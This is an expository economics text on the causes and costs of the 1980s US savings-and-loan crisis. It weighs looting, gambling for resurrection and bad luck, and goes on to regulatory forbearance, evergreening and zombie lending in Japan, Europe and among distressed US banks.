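| | Gambling | Looting | Bad luck or inexperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan records | Careful enough to collect if the bet wins | Missing or false | Sound, or poor through ignorance |
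| Payments to owners | Large mainly after a win | Early, and as large as owners can get away with | In line with real profits |
| Ownership | More risk where shareholders are in control | More failures where shareholders are in control, above all a single owner | No difference between similar thrifts in the same place |
| Timing | Risk rises after net worth has fallen | Starts whenever owners can take out more than the thrift is worth, even if it is solvent | Losses follow interest rates and property prices |

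### How an owner can profit from bankruptcy

Akerlof and Romer separated looting from gambling by building a model of looting in which everybody knows how each investment will turn out. A thrift has a true net worth of V, and its owner can pay himself at most M before the insurer steps in. He runs the thrift normally if M is less than V, but takes M and lets the thrift default if M is greater than V.

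Suppose a thrift has assets of 100 and deposits of 97, so V is 3. If M is 2, the owner can take out 2 now and the remaining 1 is still his, so he gets 3 in all, and any money the thrift wastes is his own. Suppose instead that loose accounting raises M to 8. The owner takes in 8 of new deposits and pays the money to himself. The thrift then has assets of 100 and deposits of 105, and the insurer must cover the shortfall of 5.

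A thrift owner who plans to default no longer cares what its assets are worth. For example, he would go ahead with a hopeless building project that cut their value from 100 to 80 if the fees from it inflated the thrift's reported profits and let him take out 10 instead of 8.

| | Owner receives | Insurer pays | Value destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the thrift normally | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes 8 and defaults | 8 | 5 | 0 |
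| Backs the bad project, takes 10 and defaults | 10 | 27 | 20 |

The project brings the owner an extra 2 and costs the insurer an extra 22. Akerlof and Romer chose the word "looting" because looters in a riot likewise destroy far more than they carry away. The owner in this example was solvent at the start and chose bankruptcy because it paid better, whereas a gambler hopes that his thrift will survive.

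The model also allows for fraud. Illegal payments raise M, but the owner has to subtract what he expects prosecution and lawsuits to cost him. If fraud would let him take 16 instead of 10, and he estimates that cost at 4, he gains 2 by committing it.

In the 1980s, the accounting rules could push M above V without fraud. For instance, a thrift could write off goodwill slowly, which let it report a profit from taking over an insolvent thrift. In Akerlof and Romer's example, the buyer could pay its owners an extra $43 million a year for seven years, although the takeover was actually costing it $80 million a year.

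### Missing loan files

Akerlof and Romer argued against honest gambling as the explanation, mainly because failed thrifts had made loans so carelessly. Many kept no proper records and did not check what applicants told them, and some did not require an application. Someone betting on Texas property would have taken more care, because loans that dishonest borrowers failed to repay would reduce their profit if the bet succeeded.

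At Empire Savings, developers and thrift owners sold land to each other at rising prices, and a friendly appraiser then used those prices to value similar plots. The rules limited how much Empire could lend to one borrower, so it offered finder's fees to anyone who brought in another "developer" with a presentable financial statement. FCA, an Oakland thrift that reached $34 billion in assets, reportedly lent to any developer who would pay 20 per cent interest plus fees. Few sound projects earn enough to cover that rate, so it mostly attracts people who don't expect to repay.

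Two economists, Gregory Mankiw and Robert Hall, published comments alongside the paper. Mankiw thought that gambling and looting went together, because an owner who has made a reckless bet has reason to take out what he can in case it fails. He also doubted that gambling for resurrection attracts talented bankers, so terrible loans might show only that the lenders were incompetent. Finally, he warned against hindsight. The price of oil halved in 1986, but if it had doubled, he suggested, people might have regarded the owners of Texas thrifts as far-sighted.

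A high oil price could plausibly have made the projects pay. It is a weaker defence of the missing files, because even in a boom a lender needs a signed contract and a real borrower to collect anything. Either incompetence or looting would explain the missing files.

Hall made the more damaging objection that Akerlof and Romer had a lot of evidence that thrifts inflated their profits, but much less that owners took the money out. Their account of Empire did not mention what its owners received. Hall thought the managers might have got caught up in a frenzy of bad lending from which they gained little. Mankiw similarly argued that if looting was the main motive, the owners of failed thrifts should have ended up rich, and he had not seen proof that they did.

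Such proof exists for some thrifts. American Continental took $94 million out of Lincoln as payments for taxes that Lincoln barely owed. In 1988 the Southmark Corporation traded a group of companies to San Jacinto, a Houston thrift it owned, in exchange for property. An investment bank had valued the companies at $140.6 million, and regulators approved the deal. By 1990 it was clear that the companies were worth less than nothing. San Jacinto's failure cost the government about $1.4 billion. But such evidence comes mostly from lawsuits and prosecutions, as Akerlof and Romer acknowledged, so it is a poor guide to how common looting was.

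### Thrifts with shareholders and thrifts without

A better test compares stock thrifts, which had shareholders, with mutual thrifts, whose legal owners were their depositors. Those depositors seldom voted, so in practice the managers were in charge. The managers had no shares to sell if a bet succeeded, and they lost their jobs if it failed. If owners' incentives caused the losses, stock thrifts should have failed more often than mutuals, whereas bad luck should have affected both equally.

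Between 1983 and 1988, 26.8 per cent of stock thrifts failed, compared with 8.1 per cent of mutuals, according to Akerlof and Romer, who used a 1992 draft by Benjamin Esty of Harvard Business School. Esty returned to the subject in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry* (1997) and a companion paper, *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting*. Stock thrifts' total assets more than quadrupled from 1982 to 1987, while those of mutuals stayed almost constant.

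Akerlof and Romer used this comparison to estimate what the failures would have cost if every thrift had behaved like a mutual after 1982. They applied the cost of mutuals' failures per dollar of mutuals' assets to the whole industry, and got $26.8 billion in 1982 dollars. With interest, that comes to slightly less than $60 billion in 1993. The actual cost on the same basis was $140 billion.

In the Southeast, at least, the rise in interest rates hurt mutual thrifts more than stock thrifts. Benston, Carhill and Olasov (1991), in *The Failure and Survival of Thrifts*, estimated the market value of 517 thrifts there at the end of 1984. Mutuals had lost more than comparable stock thrifts, by between 1 and 1.8 per cent of assets depending on what else the calculation took into account. If the same was true elsewhere, stock thrifts failed more often than mutuals despite having had better luck.

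Location is harder to rule out, because the raw failure rates don't adjust for it. A stock thrift in Dallas and a mutual in Massachusetts faced very different property markets. Many stock thrifts were also new or had just changed hands, so their managers may have been less experienced as well as more tempted. Hall found the comparison of stock thrifts with mutuals more convincing than Akerlof and Romer's other evidence, partly because the same regulators supervised both groups. But it bothered him that 8 per cent of mutuals also failed, even though their structure rules out most kinds of looting.

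Economists had better data for a second test, the housing boom and bust of the 2000s. Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger (2025), in *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust*, studied about 1,160 small thrifts, 743 of them mutuals. Between 2007 and 2013, 11.5 per cent of the stock thrifts failed, compared with 2.3 per cent of the mutuals. Stock thrifts had also failed more often in the earlier test, but the ratio was about three to one then and about five to one this time.

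Balla and colleagues also accounted for location by estimating each thrift's chance of failure from the size of the shock to its local economy, as well as from its condition at the end of 2006, including its capital and earnings. Mutuals still failed significantly less often. Construction and land development loans, which had ruined many thrifts twenty years earlier, were the only kind of lending that predicted failure. Heavy lending on homes did not predict it, despite the collapse in house prices.

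Stock thrifts had also increased their risks more than mutuals during the boom from 2001 to 2006. Thrifts were relatively safe at the start, so few of them can have been trying to escape insolvency. The 2025 study therefore supports the view that shareholders push thrifts towards risk, but it also shows that they do so even when thrifts are solvent. The same pressure could explain part of the gap in the 1980s.

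### What investors thought of the risks

If the owners of weak thrifts gained from risk at the insurer's expense, share prices should have risen when those thrifts took more risk. Elijah Brewer tested this in 1992 on 63 publicly traded thrifts and thrift holding companies, using data for 1981 to 1987. He ranked them by their risk of failure and compared the riskiest 40 per cent with the safest 40 per cent. He measured that risk by how far their share returns would have to fall below average to wipe out the equity.

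Brewer found that when a thrift in the risky group moved money from home loans into commercial mortgages, land development or business and consumer lending, its shares made a one-time gain, but he found no significant effect in the safe group. The option theory of equity predicts this difference, since deposit insurance is worth most to the owners of thrifts that are close to failure. If investors had thought commercial lending was good business, the safe thrifts' shares should have risen too.

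Brewer and Mondschean, in *Ex ante risk and ex post collapse of S&Ls in the 1980s*, summarised that study and also examined 75 thrifts between 1987 and 1989 to see whether anyone had recognised the risks at the time. Thrifts with more junk bonds or development loans had to pay higher rates on certificates of deposit above the insurance limit. For junk bonds, this was true even before their prices fell in 1989. Uninsured depositors evidently saw the danger in advance, so it is hard to argue that these losses took everyone by surprise.

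Among the 75 thrifts, shares rose when a thrift with tangible capital below 3 per cent of assets bought more junk bonds. The purchases made no significant difference to share prices at better-capitalised thrifts.

Of all the tests, these are the best evidence for gambling rather than looting. An outside shareholder has no reason to pay more for a thrift whose managers are stealing from it, though he might if he expects a share of excessive dividends. But Brewer and Mondschean reported which effects were statistically significant without giving their size, so their article cannot show how much gambling cost. Most thrifts also had no traded shares. The risky thrifts' portfolios were not very unusual. At the end of 1987 they had 3.7 per cent of their assets in land development loans and 13.0 per cent in commercial property loans, compared with 2.7 and 8.9 per cent at the safe thrifts. Junk bonds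 were too small a share of the industry's assets to explain much of the total loss. Thrifts held $14.6 billion of them at the end of 1988, about 1 per cent of their assets, and fifty thrifts owned nearly all of them.

### Insolvent thrifts that did not gamble

The strongest evidence against the view that insolvent thrifts generally gambled comes from the Southeast. Earlier studies had mostly relied on thrifts' own accounts, which didn't show the losses on old mortgages. Benston and colleagues instead estimated the market value of each thrift's loans and deposits at the interest rates of the time. At the end of 1984, the 517 thrifts reported a combined net worth of $5.8 billion, but at market value it was minus $2.3 billion.

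They then followed the 455 thrifts that stayed open through 1988, of which 183 had been insolvent at market value in 1984. The theory predicts that insolvent thrifts would raise deposits quickly and put them into risky loans. The table compares the 77 weakest thrifts, whose net worth was below minus 3 per cent of assets, with 82 sound ones, whose net worth was between 3 and 6 per cent.

| | Weakest 77 thrifts | 82 sound thrifts |
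|---|---|---|
| Average net worth at market value, 1984 (% of assets) | −6.0 | 4.2 |
| Average net worth at market value, 1988 (% of assets) | −0.1 | 7.0 |
| Asset growth, 1985 (%) | 6.6 | 11.7 |
| Asset growth, 1986 (%) | 3.8 | 10.5 |
| Apartment and commercial mortgages, 1984 (% of assets) | 13.4 | 11.7 |
| Apartment and commercial mortgages, 1988 (% of assets) | 11.9 | 9.4 |
| Overdue loans other than mortgages, 1988 (% of such loans) | 4.0 | 1.8 |

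The weakest thrifts grew more slowly than the sound ones, and by 1988 they had reduced the share of their assets in apartment and commercial mortgages. Most of their recovery came in 1985, when interest rates fell. The one sign of greater risk is that their borrowers fell behind more often on loans other than mortgages, but consumer and commercial loans made up less than 8 per cent of these thrifts' assets.

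A comparison of surviving thrifts could miss those that gambled and lost, because they would have closed. So Benston and colleagues looked separately at the thirty-odd thrifts that failed between 1985 and 1988. Most had been insolvent at market value for some time while their accounts still showed a positive net worth. Yet on average they had not grown fast before they failed, and only a few had raised much money through deposit brokers.

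This is good evidence that many insolvent thrifts simply waited and hoped for lower interest rates. Their managers may have been naturally cautious or, as Benston and colleagues accepted, the regional supervisors in Atlanta may have restrained them. The study's method could also overvalue loans to developers, because a thrift that had lent a developer the money to pay his interest would not report any payments as overdue for years.

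The larger problem is that the worst losses were outside the Southeast. Akerlof and Romer listed about a hundred thrifts where the government's investigators had the strongest suspicions of fraud. Their failures cost $54 billion, about $30 billion of it from Texas thrifts. Ten entries on the list, some of them groups of thrifts that the insurer sold together, make up half of the cost. So most insolvent thrifts could have behaved sensibly while a few dozen reckless or dishonest ones caused much of the loss. An average over 517 thrifts in the Southeast cannot show whether that happened in Texas.

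### How far was it bad luck?

Interest rates caused the original insolvencies, and in the Southeast they alone explain most of the gap between thrifts' reported worth in 1984 and their actual worth. After that, changes in rates mostly helped thrifts, so they cannot explain why insolvent thrifts lost more in the second half of the decade. James Barth and Michael Bradley, whose work Benston and colleagues summarised, found that thrifts whose own accounts showed they were insolvent lost 1.2 per cent of assets in 1985, 5.2 per cent in 1986 and 7.7 per cent in 1987.

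Those figures could reflect failed gambles or honest loans that went bad when property prices fell, and thrifts often reported such loan losses late. The figures are also partly circular, since each year's insolvent group includes thrifts that had just become insolvent by losing a lot of money.

The case for blaming the property market is strongest in the states that depended on oil. A Houston thrift that had lent carefully on offices in 1982 would still have lost money when its borrowers' tenants, many of them energy companies, cut back. Benston and colleagues noted that thrifts were exposed to any local slump because they lent mainly on nearby property. But they pointed out that many thrifts survived in the hardest-hit states, and many failed in states where property prices did not fall much.

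Inexperience is harder to measure. Benston and colleagues reviewed two studies of 1984 to 1988, which found that the thrifts that stuck to home mortgages were the most profitable and those that tried unfamiliar business did badly. Managers who had only made home loans may have misjudged shopping centres, or thrifts already losing money may have tried new kinds of lending to save themselves. The studies could not show whether the new lending or the losses came first.

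Akerlof and Romer also suggested that looters may have caused some of the bad luck. In 1983 a fifth of the office space was empty in both Houston and Dallas–Fort Worth. Developers in Houston then cut back sharply on new offices, but construction in Dallas and Fort Worth peaked in 1985. Only about a tenth of the office space there depended on energy firms, compared with nearly half in Houston, so oil had less influence on the boom and the bust. Akerlof and Romer suspected the thrifts, because Dallas was the centre of the Texas thrift industry.

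Their explanation assumes that some developers study vacancies and population, while others judge demand by the price of land. Suppose looters finance projects that use an extra 100 plots. The price of land rises, and developers who rely on prices conclude that more people must want buildings, so they buy more land. If nine in ten developers rely on prices, the price rises by as much as if demand had grown by 1,000 plots. Honest developers and their lenders then lose money in the crash.

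Hall thought this required incredible naivety, because anyone who read the property trade press would have known about the empty offices. He did not dispute that Dallas had overbuilt, and he accepted that lavish thrift lending explained part of it. So even without the tenfold effect, some careful lenders in Dallas probably lost money because reckless ones had financed too many buildings.

### Dividing the bill

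The comparison with mutuals is the best available starting point for dividing up the $140 billion. If all thrifts had behaved like mutuals, failures would have cost nearly $60 billion. Akerlof and Romer thought misconduct at mutuals accounted for about $4 billion of the 1982 figure, or roughly $9 billion with interest. That leaves around $50 billion, a little over a third of the total, for old interest-rate losses, the property slump and ordinary mistakes.

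Stock thrifts added the other $80 billion to $90 billion. This figure is best treated as an upper estimate for gambling and looting combined, because it also includes losses by honest newcomers who expanded just before property prices fell. The Congressional Budget Office attributed more than half of a $127 billion cost to delay in closing thrifts that were already insolvent by their own accounting. The cost of delay overlaps with all three explanations, because delay let interest build up on old losses and gave gamblers and looters more time.

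Separating gambling from looting is much harder. If looting caused all $54 billion of the losses at thrifts suspected of fraud, it would account for nearly two-fifths of total thrift losses and leave about a fifth for gambling. Looting's true share could be lower, because the $54 billion includes some old interest-rate losses and failed bets, or higher, because the list of suspected thrifts omits Empire, Vernon and any looters investigators missed. Ely's estimate of $5 billion for crime does not necessarily conflict with the larger figure, because looting can cost far more than the looters take. In the worked example, the owner's gain of 10 cost the insurer 27, and at Lincoln the $94 million in tax payments was under 4 per cent of the eventual cost to taxpayers.

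Stock thrifts would fail more often than mutuals whether their owners were gambling or looting, so failure rates cannot show which one occurred. Rapid growth and loans to developers are also consistent with both. Investigators would need to know what each owner took out of his thrift and whether he expected its loans to be repaid. Even then, an owner could have done both, by betting insured deposits on land and overpaying himself while he waited for the result.

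## Why do supervisors keep zombie banks open, and what do those banks do?

A thrift owner could bet insured deposits on land only while a supervisor let the thrift stay open. Supervisors practice forbearance when they let an institution stay open even though it is insolvent or breaks capital rules. During the thrift crisis, forbearance lasted for most of a decade, often after examiners had reported the problems. Edward Kane argued that the officials in charge were gambling too, since they risked their own careers while depositors and taxpayers stood to bear most of the loss.

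### The supervisor's bet

Kane (1989), in *How Incentive-Incompatible Deposit-Insurance Funds Fail*, described an official who discovers large hidden losses at the banks he insures and can either reveal them or cover them up. If they stay hidden until he has moved to a better job, he has made what Kane called a clean getaway. If they come out while he is still in charge, his career suffers badly. Revealing them himself does less damage to his career, but still some, because people tend to blame whoever announces bad news.

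Write G for the value of his career after a clean getaway, M for its value after a meltdown, R for its value if he tells the truth, and p for the chance that a cover-up succeeds. Covering up pays him when

pG + (1 − p)M > R.

In Kane's example, a getaway, in which the losses stay hidden until the official leaves office, is worth 60 to him, telling the truth is worth 30, and a meltdown is worth 20. Covering up is then the better choice whenever the chance of a getaway is above one in four. An official could therefore do better by hiding the losses even if he thought they would probably come out during his term.

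Kane assumed that R and M both fall as the hidden losses grow. Suppose that after two years of delay R has dropped to 22 and M to 18. The official now does better by continuing the cover-up whenever p is above 4/42, or just under one in ten. Like a bank owner whose stake has been wiped out, he has less and less to lose by carrying on. The cost to the insurer affects his decision only through his reputation.

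The model deliberately assumes a selfish official who plans only as far as his next job. Kane thought frequent elections and the rapid turnover of agency heads made this short-sightedness reasonable, especially because a rival party might be in office when the losses had to be covered. But an honest official who expects interest rates to fall would also keep insolvent banks open. To tell the two apart, we need to know what officials had been told and when.

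### Ohio and Maryland

Kane found unusually good records in two states. In late 1984, eleven state-based funds insured about 650 thrifts outside the federal system. Ohio's fund promised to cover deposits in full, and its seal prominently displayed the word "Ohio", so many savers wrongly assumed the state formally backed it.

The fund's largest member, Home State Savings, did a great deal of business with ESM, a Florida securities firm that was secretly insolvent. In June 1982 Home State borrowed $84 million from ESM and, as collateral, handed over securities that had cost $209 million. If ESM could not return them, Home State stood to lose the $125 million difference. A state examiner, Sylvester Hentschel, pointed out that Home State's net worth was less than $12 million and that the whole insurance fund had only about $65 million. In February 1983 he held back his working copy of the report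 past its deadline so he could warn an incoming superintendent about the "time-bomb".

The state's superintendents regularly overrode their examiners. They accepted promises that Home State did not keep and let it open new branches, while the fund approved every dividend Home State asked to pay. Home State's assets grew from $562 million at the end of 1982 to $1,438 million two years later. ESM failed on 4 March 1985, and within days depositors had withdrawn more than $150 million from Home State. Officials then found a shortfall of roughly $165 million, more than the $134 million in the fund. On 15 March the governor shut the fund's other 70 thrifts, though Kane considered about 50 of them sound.

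Maryland's fund had even longer warning. In 1978 it wrote that Jeffrey Levitt, an officer of a thrift called First Progressive, had diverted the thrift's money to his own use. In 1982 the fund nevertheless approved a loan that helped Levitt and a partner tighten their control of First Progressive. The thrift later merged into Old Court, which paid high rates for deposits and lent heavily to builders. In August 1984 the fund's staff recommended ordering Old Court to stop making new construction and land loans. A committee unanimously backed an order in December, and the board agreed in February 1985, but the fund never issued it.

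After Ohio's collapse, the fund's officials persuaded the state administration to have a bill withdrawn. The bill would have required thrifts to say in their advertisements that the state did not fully back them. Two months later the governor limited withdrawals at all 102 insured thrifts to $1,000 a month. By January 1986 the estimated loss at Old Court alone was $208 million.

These records prove that supervisors had been warned, but they don't explain why the supervisors waited. By 1983 an Ohio superintendent could reasonably have feared that closing Home State would bankrupt the fund and start a run. That fear is a much weaker excuse for waiting in 1980, when examiners first found the problem and the losses were still small. North Carolina's fund, which had plenty of capital, responded to the same crisis by urging its members to apply for federal insurance and winding itself down in an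 orderly way. Maryland and Ohio had left themselves without that option. The governors of both states also suffered politically, since their campaigns for federal office collapsed.

### What the delay cost

Studies that count only failed thrifts exaggerate the cost of forbearance because they omit the thrifts that recovered. DeGennaro and Thomson (1992), in *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, avoided this by starting with all 996 federally insured thrifts that fell short of capital standards at the end of 1979. They set aside 44 that closed or merged during 1980 and followed the other 952 until July 1992.

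| What had happened by July 1992 | Thrifts |
|---|---|
| Closed as a separate institution | 361 |
| Merged into a thrift that later closed | 171 |
| In government conservatorship, or merged into a thrift that was | 29 |
| Merged into a surviving thrift or bought by a bank | 205 |
| Still independent | 186 |

DeGennaro and Thomson estimated that closing all the insolvent thrifts among the 952 in 1980 would have cost $8.36 billion. The 361 that closed separately eventually cost $49.7 billion. That is $20.34 billion when discounted to 1980 at the interest rate on government debt, or 2.4 times the estimated cost of closing the insolvent thrifts that year.

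The comparison depends heavily on the cost of closing a thrift and selling its assets. DeGennaro and Thomson allowed 0.5 per cent of assets for legal and administrative expenses. Kane and Yu (1994), in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab for the FSLIC Mess?*, considered this far too low and cited a study of bank failures that put such expenses at 10 per cent. The 952 thrifts had about $140 billion of assets, so at 10 per cent prompt closure would have cost almost $22 billion, slightly more than waiting. James Thomson thought the right figure for banks was about 3.5 per cent, which puts the cost of prompt closure at $12.6 billion.

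Actual closures suggest that the original estimate was reasonable. It equals 6 per cent of the thrifts' assets, and the thrifts that the insurer dealt with in 1981 and 1982 cost it 5.5 and 4.6 per cent of theirs. Those deals were cheap partly because the insurer let buyers count goodwill as capital, so the true cost was higher. In the other direction, the $20.34 billion leaves out any losses on 103 of the 171 thrifts that merged into ones that later closed, because those 103 had joined thrifts outside the study. Waiting probably cost more than acting, though perhaps by less than a factor of 2.4.

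Kane and Yu examined the years 1985 to 1989. At the end of 1985, 1,073 thrifts were insolvent at market value, with a combined shortfall of $31.8 billion. For each year, they compared the cost of closing every insolvent thrift immediately with the cost of doing so a year later. They assumed disposal costs of 9 per cent of assets and charged the insurer a 20 per cent return on the capital it was in effect lending.

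| Wait one year from the end of | Insurer's gain or loss on existing zombies ($bn) | Shortfall at newly insolvent thrifts ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | −9.8 | 10.4 |
| 1986 | +15.7 | 4.2 |
| 1987 | −12.1 | 23.5 |
| 1988 | +29.0 | 18.1 |

The gains on existing zombies exceeded the losses by $22.8 billion, even after a steep 20 per cent charge against waiting. The last of these gains may be overstated, because the closure costs for 1989 omit 281 thrifts in conservatorship. But newly insolvent thrifts added $56.2 billion in shortfalls over the same years. Kane and Yu argued that zombies helped to cause these insolvencies by paying too much for deposits and lending too cheaply, which reduced profits at sound thrifts. They did not estimate how much of the new shortfall zombies caused, but if it was even half, waiting cost the insurer more than it saved.

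### Booms and busts in the states that waited

A study of whole states can detect some of this damage to healthy lenders. In *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Hundtofte (2017) measured how much of each state's banking industry had too little capital but stayed open between 1984 and 1988, then compared the states' economic growth.

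A simple comparison could mislead if supervisors were more lenient where they expected trouble. Hundtofte therefore used two sources of variation that had little to do with a state's prospects in the 1980s: whether the state had historically chartered savings banks, which the better-funded FDIC supervised, and how lenient supervisors had been in the other states of the same Federal Home Loan Bank district. He also allowed trends to differ by region.

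While forbearance lasted, it had no clear effect on states' total output. In states with more forbearance, house prices rose faster and lenders held more high-risk property loans, even as vacancy rates rose. After 1989 the boom reversed. A state with one standard deviation more forbearance then grew about 1 percentage point a year more slowly, a large difference given that growth averaged 3 per cent a year over the whole period. Incomes in neighbouring counties across state borders showed a similar pattern.

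The result rests on only 50 states, and Hundtofte's method works only if the old savings bank charters and the district boundaries didn't affect growth in any other way. He also found that, among institutions with capital below 3 per cent of assets, those with more capital held more high-risk loans. Institutions in lenient states made more of these loans whatever their own capital, which fits Kane's view that zombies push their competitors into risk but not the view that only insolvent owners gamble.

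### When waiting makes sense

Losses caused by rising interest rates can disappear when rates fall, as many did after 1982. Closing hundreds of thrifts at once would also have meant selling their loans and buildings to a few buyers at low prices. In *The Cost of Buying Time*, Thomson (1993) thought forbearance had been a mistake but acknowledged that George Benston and Mike Carhill had found it not particularly costly. Benston and Carhill argued that many troubled thrifts avoided excessive risks, as the earlier evidence from the Southeast suggests.

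Thomson also accepted that supervisors could not have closed large numbers of thrifts without money that the president and Congress were unwilling to provide. According to Hundtofte, the thrift insurer had only 34 employees in 1980, and its reserves would have covered less than a quarter of the cost of closing its insolvent institutions. The FDIC, by contrast, had more than 3,500 employees, including 460 who specialised in liquidating banks, and $11 billion to meet costs of about the same amount.

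The FDIC's treatment of savings banks is the best argument for patience. Like thrifts, these banks made long mortgages and lost money when interest rates rose. Under the Garn–St Germain Act, the FDIC gave some of them promissory notes in exchange for "net worth certificates", which let them report more capital while they waited for rates to fall. According to the FDIC's later history of the programme, about three-quarters of the 29 participating banks recovered without further help.

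This success does not show that the thrift insurer was right to wait. The FDIC had the staff to watch the banks it was helping and the money to close those that got worse. Most savings banks were also mutuals, so they had no shareholders to gain from a reckless bet. Waiting was sensible for a bank that had lost money on interest rates and would stick to home loans, but much more dangerous for a thrift that could raise any amount of insured money and lend it to developers.

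### How a bank keeps a bad borrower alive

A bank can also hide its losses without looking for new risks. Evergreening means lending more to a borrower who cannot repay, so that the bank does not have to record the old loan as a loss. Thrifts did something similar when they lent developers the money to pay the interest on their loans.

Suppose a bank has deposits of 95 and assets of 100, including a loan of 10 to a builder whose business is failing. The builder owes interest of 0.5 this year and needs another 1 to pay his staff. If the bank calls in the loan, it will recover only 4 and must record a loss of 6, which is more than its capital of 5.

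Instead it lends him another 1.5. He pays back 0.5 as interest, which the bank counts as income, and spends the remaining 1. The bank now records his loan at 11.5, although it could still recover only 4. Ignoring the bank's other income and costs, the choice looks like this:

| | Call in the loan | Lend another 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported capital | −1 | 5.5 |
| True capital | −1 | −2 |

The bank reports a profit for a year in which it lost another 1. Next year the builder will owe more interest, and the bank will have even more reason to lend him the money to pay it. Supervisors who would rather not find an insolvent bank have little reason to question the loan's value, so evergreening and forbearance support each other.

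### Zombie lending in Japan

Japan had the conditions for evergreening in the 1990s. Land and share prices had collapsed, large companies could not repay their banks, and the government was reluctant to make those banks admit their losses. In *Unnatural Selection* (2005), Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren examined lending by individual banks to individual listed companies from 1993 to 1999. They found that companies in worse financial condition were more likely to receive additional credit, although banks normally lend less to a company as its finances deteriorate.

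The pattern of lending to troubled companies was stronger at banks whose reported capital was close to the legal minimum. Those banks had the most to fear from recording a loss, so customers' needs alone cannot explain the lending, although troubled companies do ask for more money and a bank that knows a customer well may be right to help. Close corporate ties between banks and borrowers also encouraged such lending.

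In *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap (2008) examined how banks' propping up of some firms affected other companies. They could not see directly which firms banks were propping up, so they calculated the lowest interest bill that even a very safe borrower could expect, and classed a listed company as a zombie if it paid less. Before 1993, between 5 and 15 per cent of the companies they studied were zombies. By the early 2000s about 30 per cent were, and they held about 15 per cent of total assets.

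In industries where zombie companies became more common, healthy companies invested less and hired fewer workers. Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap argued that zombies kept workers and customers that would otherwise have gone to better firms. A slump could produce part of the same pattern by creating more zombies in an industry and giving its healthy companies less reason to expand. The low interest payments are good evidence of subsidised lending, but the estimated harm to healthy firms is less certain.

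American states with more forbearance at first had the opposite experience, with more jobs both created and destroyed. The source of the losses may explain the difference. In 1982 most thrifts' borrowers were paying on time, so those thrifts had no failing borrowers to keep afloat and had to find new business if they wanted to recover. Japanese banks had lost money on particular customers and could postpone the losses by lending those customers more.

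### Weak banks in the euro area

*Whatever It Takes* (Acharya and colleagues, 2019) studuies the effects of the European Central Bank's 2012 promise to buy the bonds of troubled governments if necessary. The promise raised bond prices, which added to the capital of banks that held the bonds, but some banks remained weak. These banks were more likely to lend to risky companies at interest rates below what the safest companies paid. The borrowers generally kept the money as cash instead of investing it or hiring people.

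Portuguese loan records provide more direct evidence that banks were hiding losses. In 2011 European regulators unexpectedly raised capital requirements for some of the country's banks. In *When Losses Turn into Loans* (2023), Laura Blattner, Luísa Farinha and Francisca Rebelo found that these banks cut lending overall but shifted credit towards struggling firms for which they had under-reported loan losses. Blattner and her colleagues estimated that the resulting misuse of labour and capital accounted for 20 per cent of the fall in Portuguese productivity in 2012. Requiring more capital can therefore encourage evergreening if banks can meet the requirement by concealing losses.

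### Is evergreening a gamble?

Lending more to a struggling borrower is a gamble if the borrower might recover. Suppose the builder has a one-in-ten chance of repaying the full 11.5, and otherwise the bank recovers 4. The bank recovers 4.75 on average, but it has to lend another 1 to get that, so it would do better to take 4 at the start. Its owners still prefer to lend. If the builder recovers, the bank has capital of 5.5, so they expect 0.55 instead of nothing, and the deposit insurer bears the loss if he does not. This is gambling for resurrection, even though the bank has made no risky loans to new customers.

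If the builder has no chance of recovering, the managers are paying 1 just to conceal a loss for another year. They may hope that something else will save the bank, or they may want to keep their jobs. The loan becomes better for everyone as the builder's chance of recovering rises. At one in five, the bank gets back 5.5 on average, so it gains 0.5 by helping him and the loan is sound business.

Evergreening is therefore best understood as a way of hiding a loss. It becomes gambling for resurrection only when the bank is relying on an unlikely recovery. The bank also stands to gain less than it would from a bet on land or shares, because a borrower who recovers repays only what he owes. The studies of Japan and the euro area show that weak banks supported weak borrowers, but they cannot show how often the bankers expected repayment. An evergreening bank may grow slowly and report few bad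 loans, so a researcher who looks only for rapid growth or new kinds of lending could mistake it for a cautious one.

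## Do banks in distress usually gamble?

A bank that wanted to gamble for resurrection would raise more deposits, make riskier loans and avoid asking its owners for more money. Most weak commercial banks in the United States have done the reverse. *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020) examined nearly 16,000 commercial banks in 1985–1994 and about 8,000 in 2005–2014, two periods that each included a banking crisis. In the year after a bank got into trouble, it typically lent less, cut its dividends and raised its capital.

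### What weak commercial banks did

Ben-David and colleagues counted a bank as distressed if it ranked in the lowest tenth for the period on both equity as a share of assets and the Z-score, which measures how far a bank is from using up its capital. The Z-score is the bank's average return on assets over four quarters plus its capital ratio, divided by the standard deviation of those returns.

A bank with capital of 6 per cent of assets, an average quarterly return of 0.2 per cent and a standard deviation of returns of 0.4 per cent has a Z-score of (6 + 0.2)/0.4 = 15.5. It would have counted as distressed in 1985–1994 because it was below the cut-offs of 6.03 per cent for capital and 17.8 for the Z-score. In the later period the cut-off for capital was 7.65 per cent. Distressed banks were about 20 percentage points more likely than others to fail within three years, and the failure rate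 for all banks was about 2 per cent.

The first version of the study, in 2019, reported that distressed banks raised their capital ratios over the following year by about 0.80 percentage points in the earlier period and 0.55 in the later one. The 2020 revision puts the increase at about 0.8 points in both periods, except during the financial crisis. In 2009–2011, distressed banks that received no government capital raised their ratios by only about 0.3 points. The typical distressed bank had capital equal to 4.3 per cent of assets in the earlier period and 5.7 per cent in the later one, so an extra 0.8 points was a large improvement.

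Compared with healthier banks, distressed banks cut their lending by about 9 per cent in the earlier period and 8 per cent in the later one. They cut dividends by between a quarter and a third, closed branches and laid off staff. They also offered slightly lower interest rates on deposits, whereas insolvent thrifts in Texas had offered higher ones.

Distressed banks were losing about 7 per cent of their equity each quarter, and much of the money that replaced it came from their parent companies. This is hard to reconcile with gambling for resurrection, because an owner who puts 10 into a bank with a net worth of −10 only saves the insurer 10 and still owns nothing. The parent companies must have thought these banks were worth saving, unless supervisors forced them to pay.

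Formal supervision was not the main reason for this caution. Ben-David and colleagues got similar results when they excluded banks restricted under the 1991 early-intervention law. Distressed banks raised capital more than 50 per cent faster in the first few years after that law than before it, but the difference had disappeared by 2005–2014. Supervisors can also pressure banks informally, which excluding the restricted banks would not detect.

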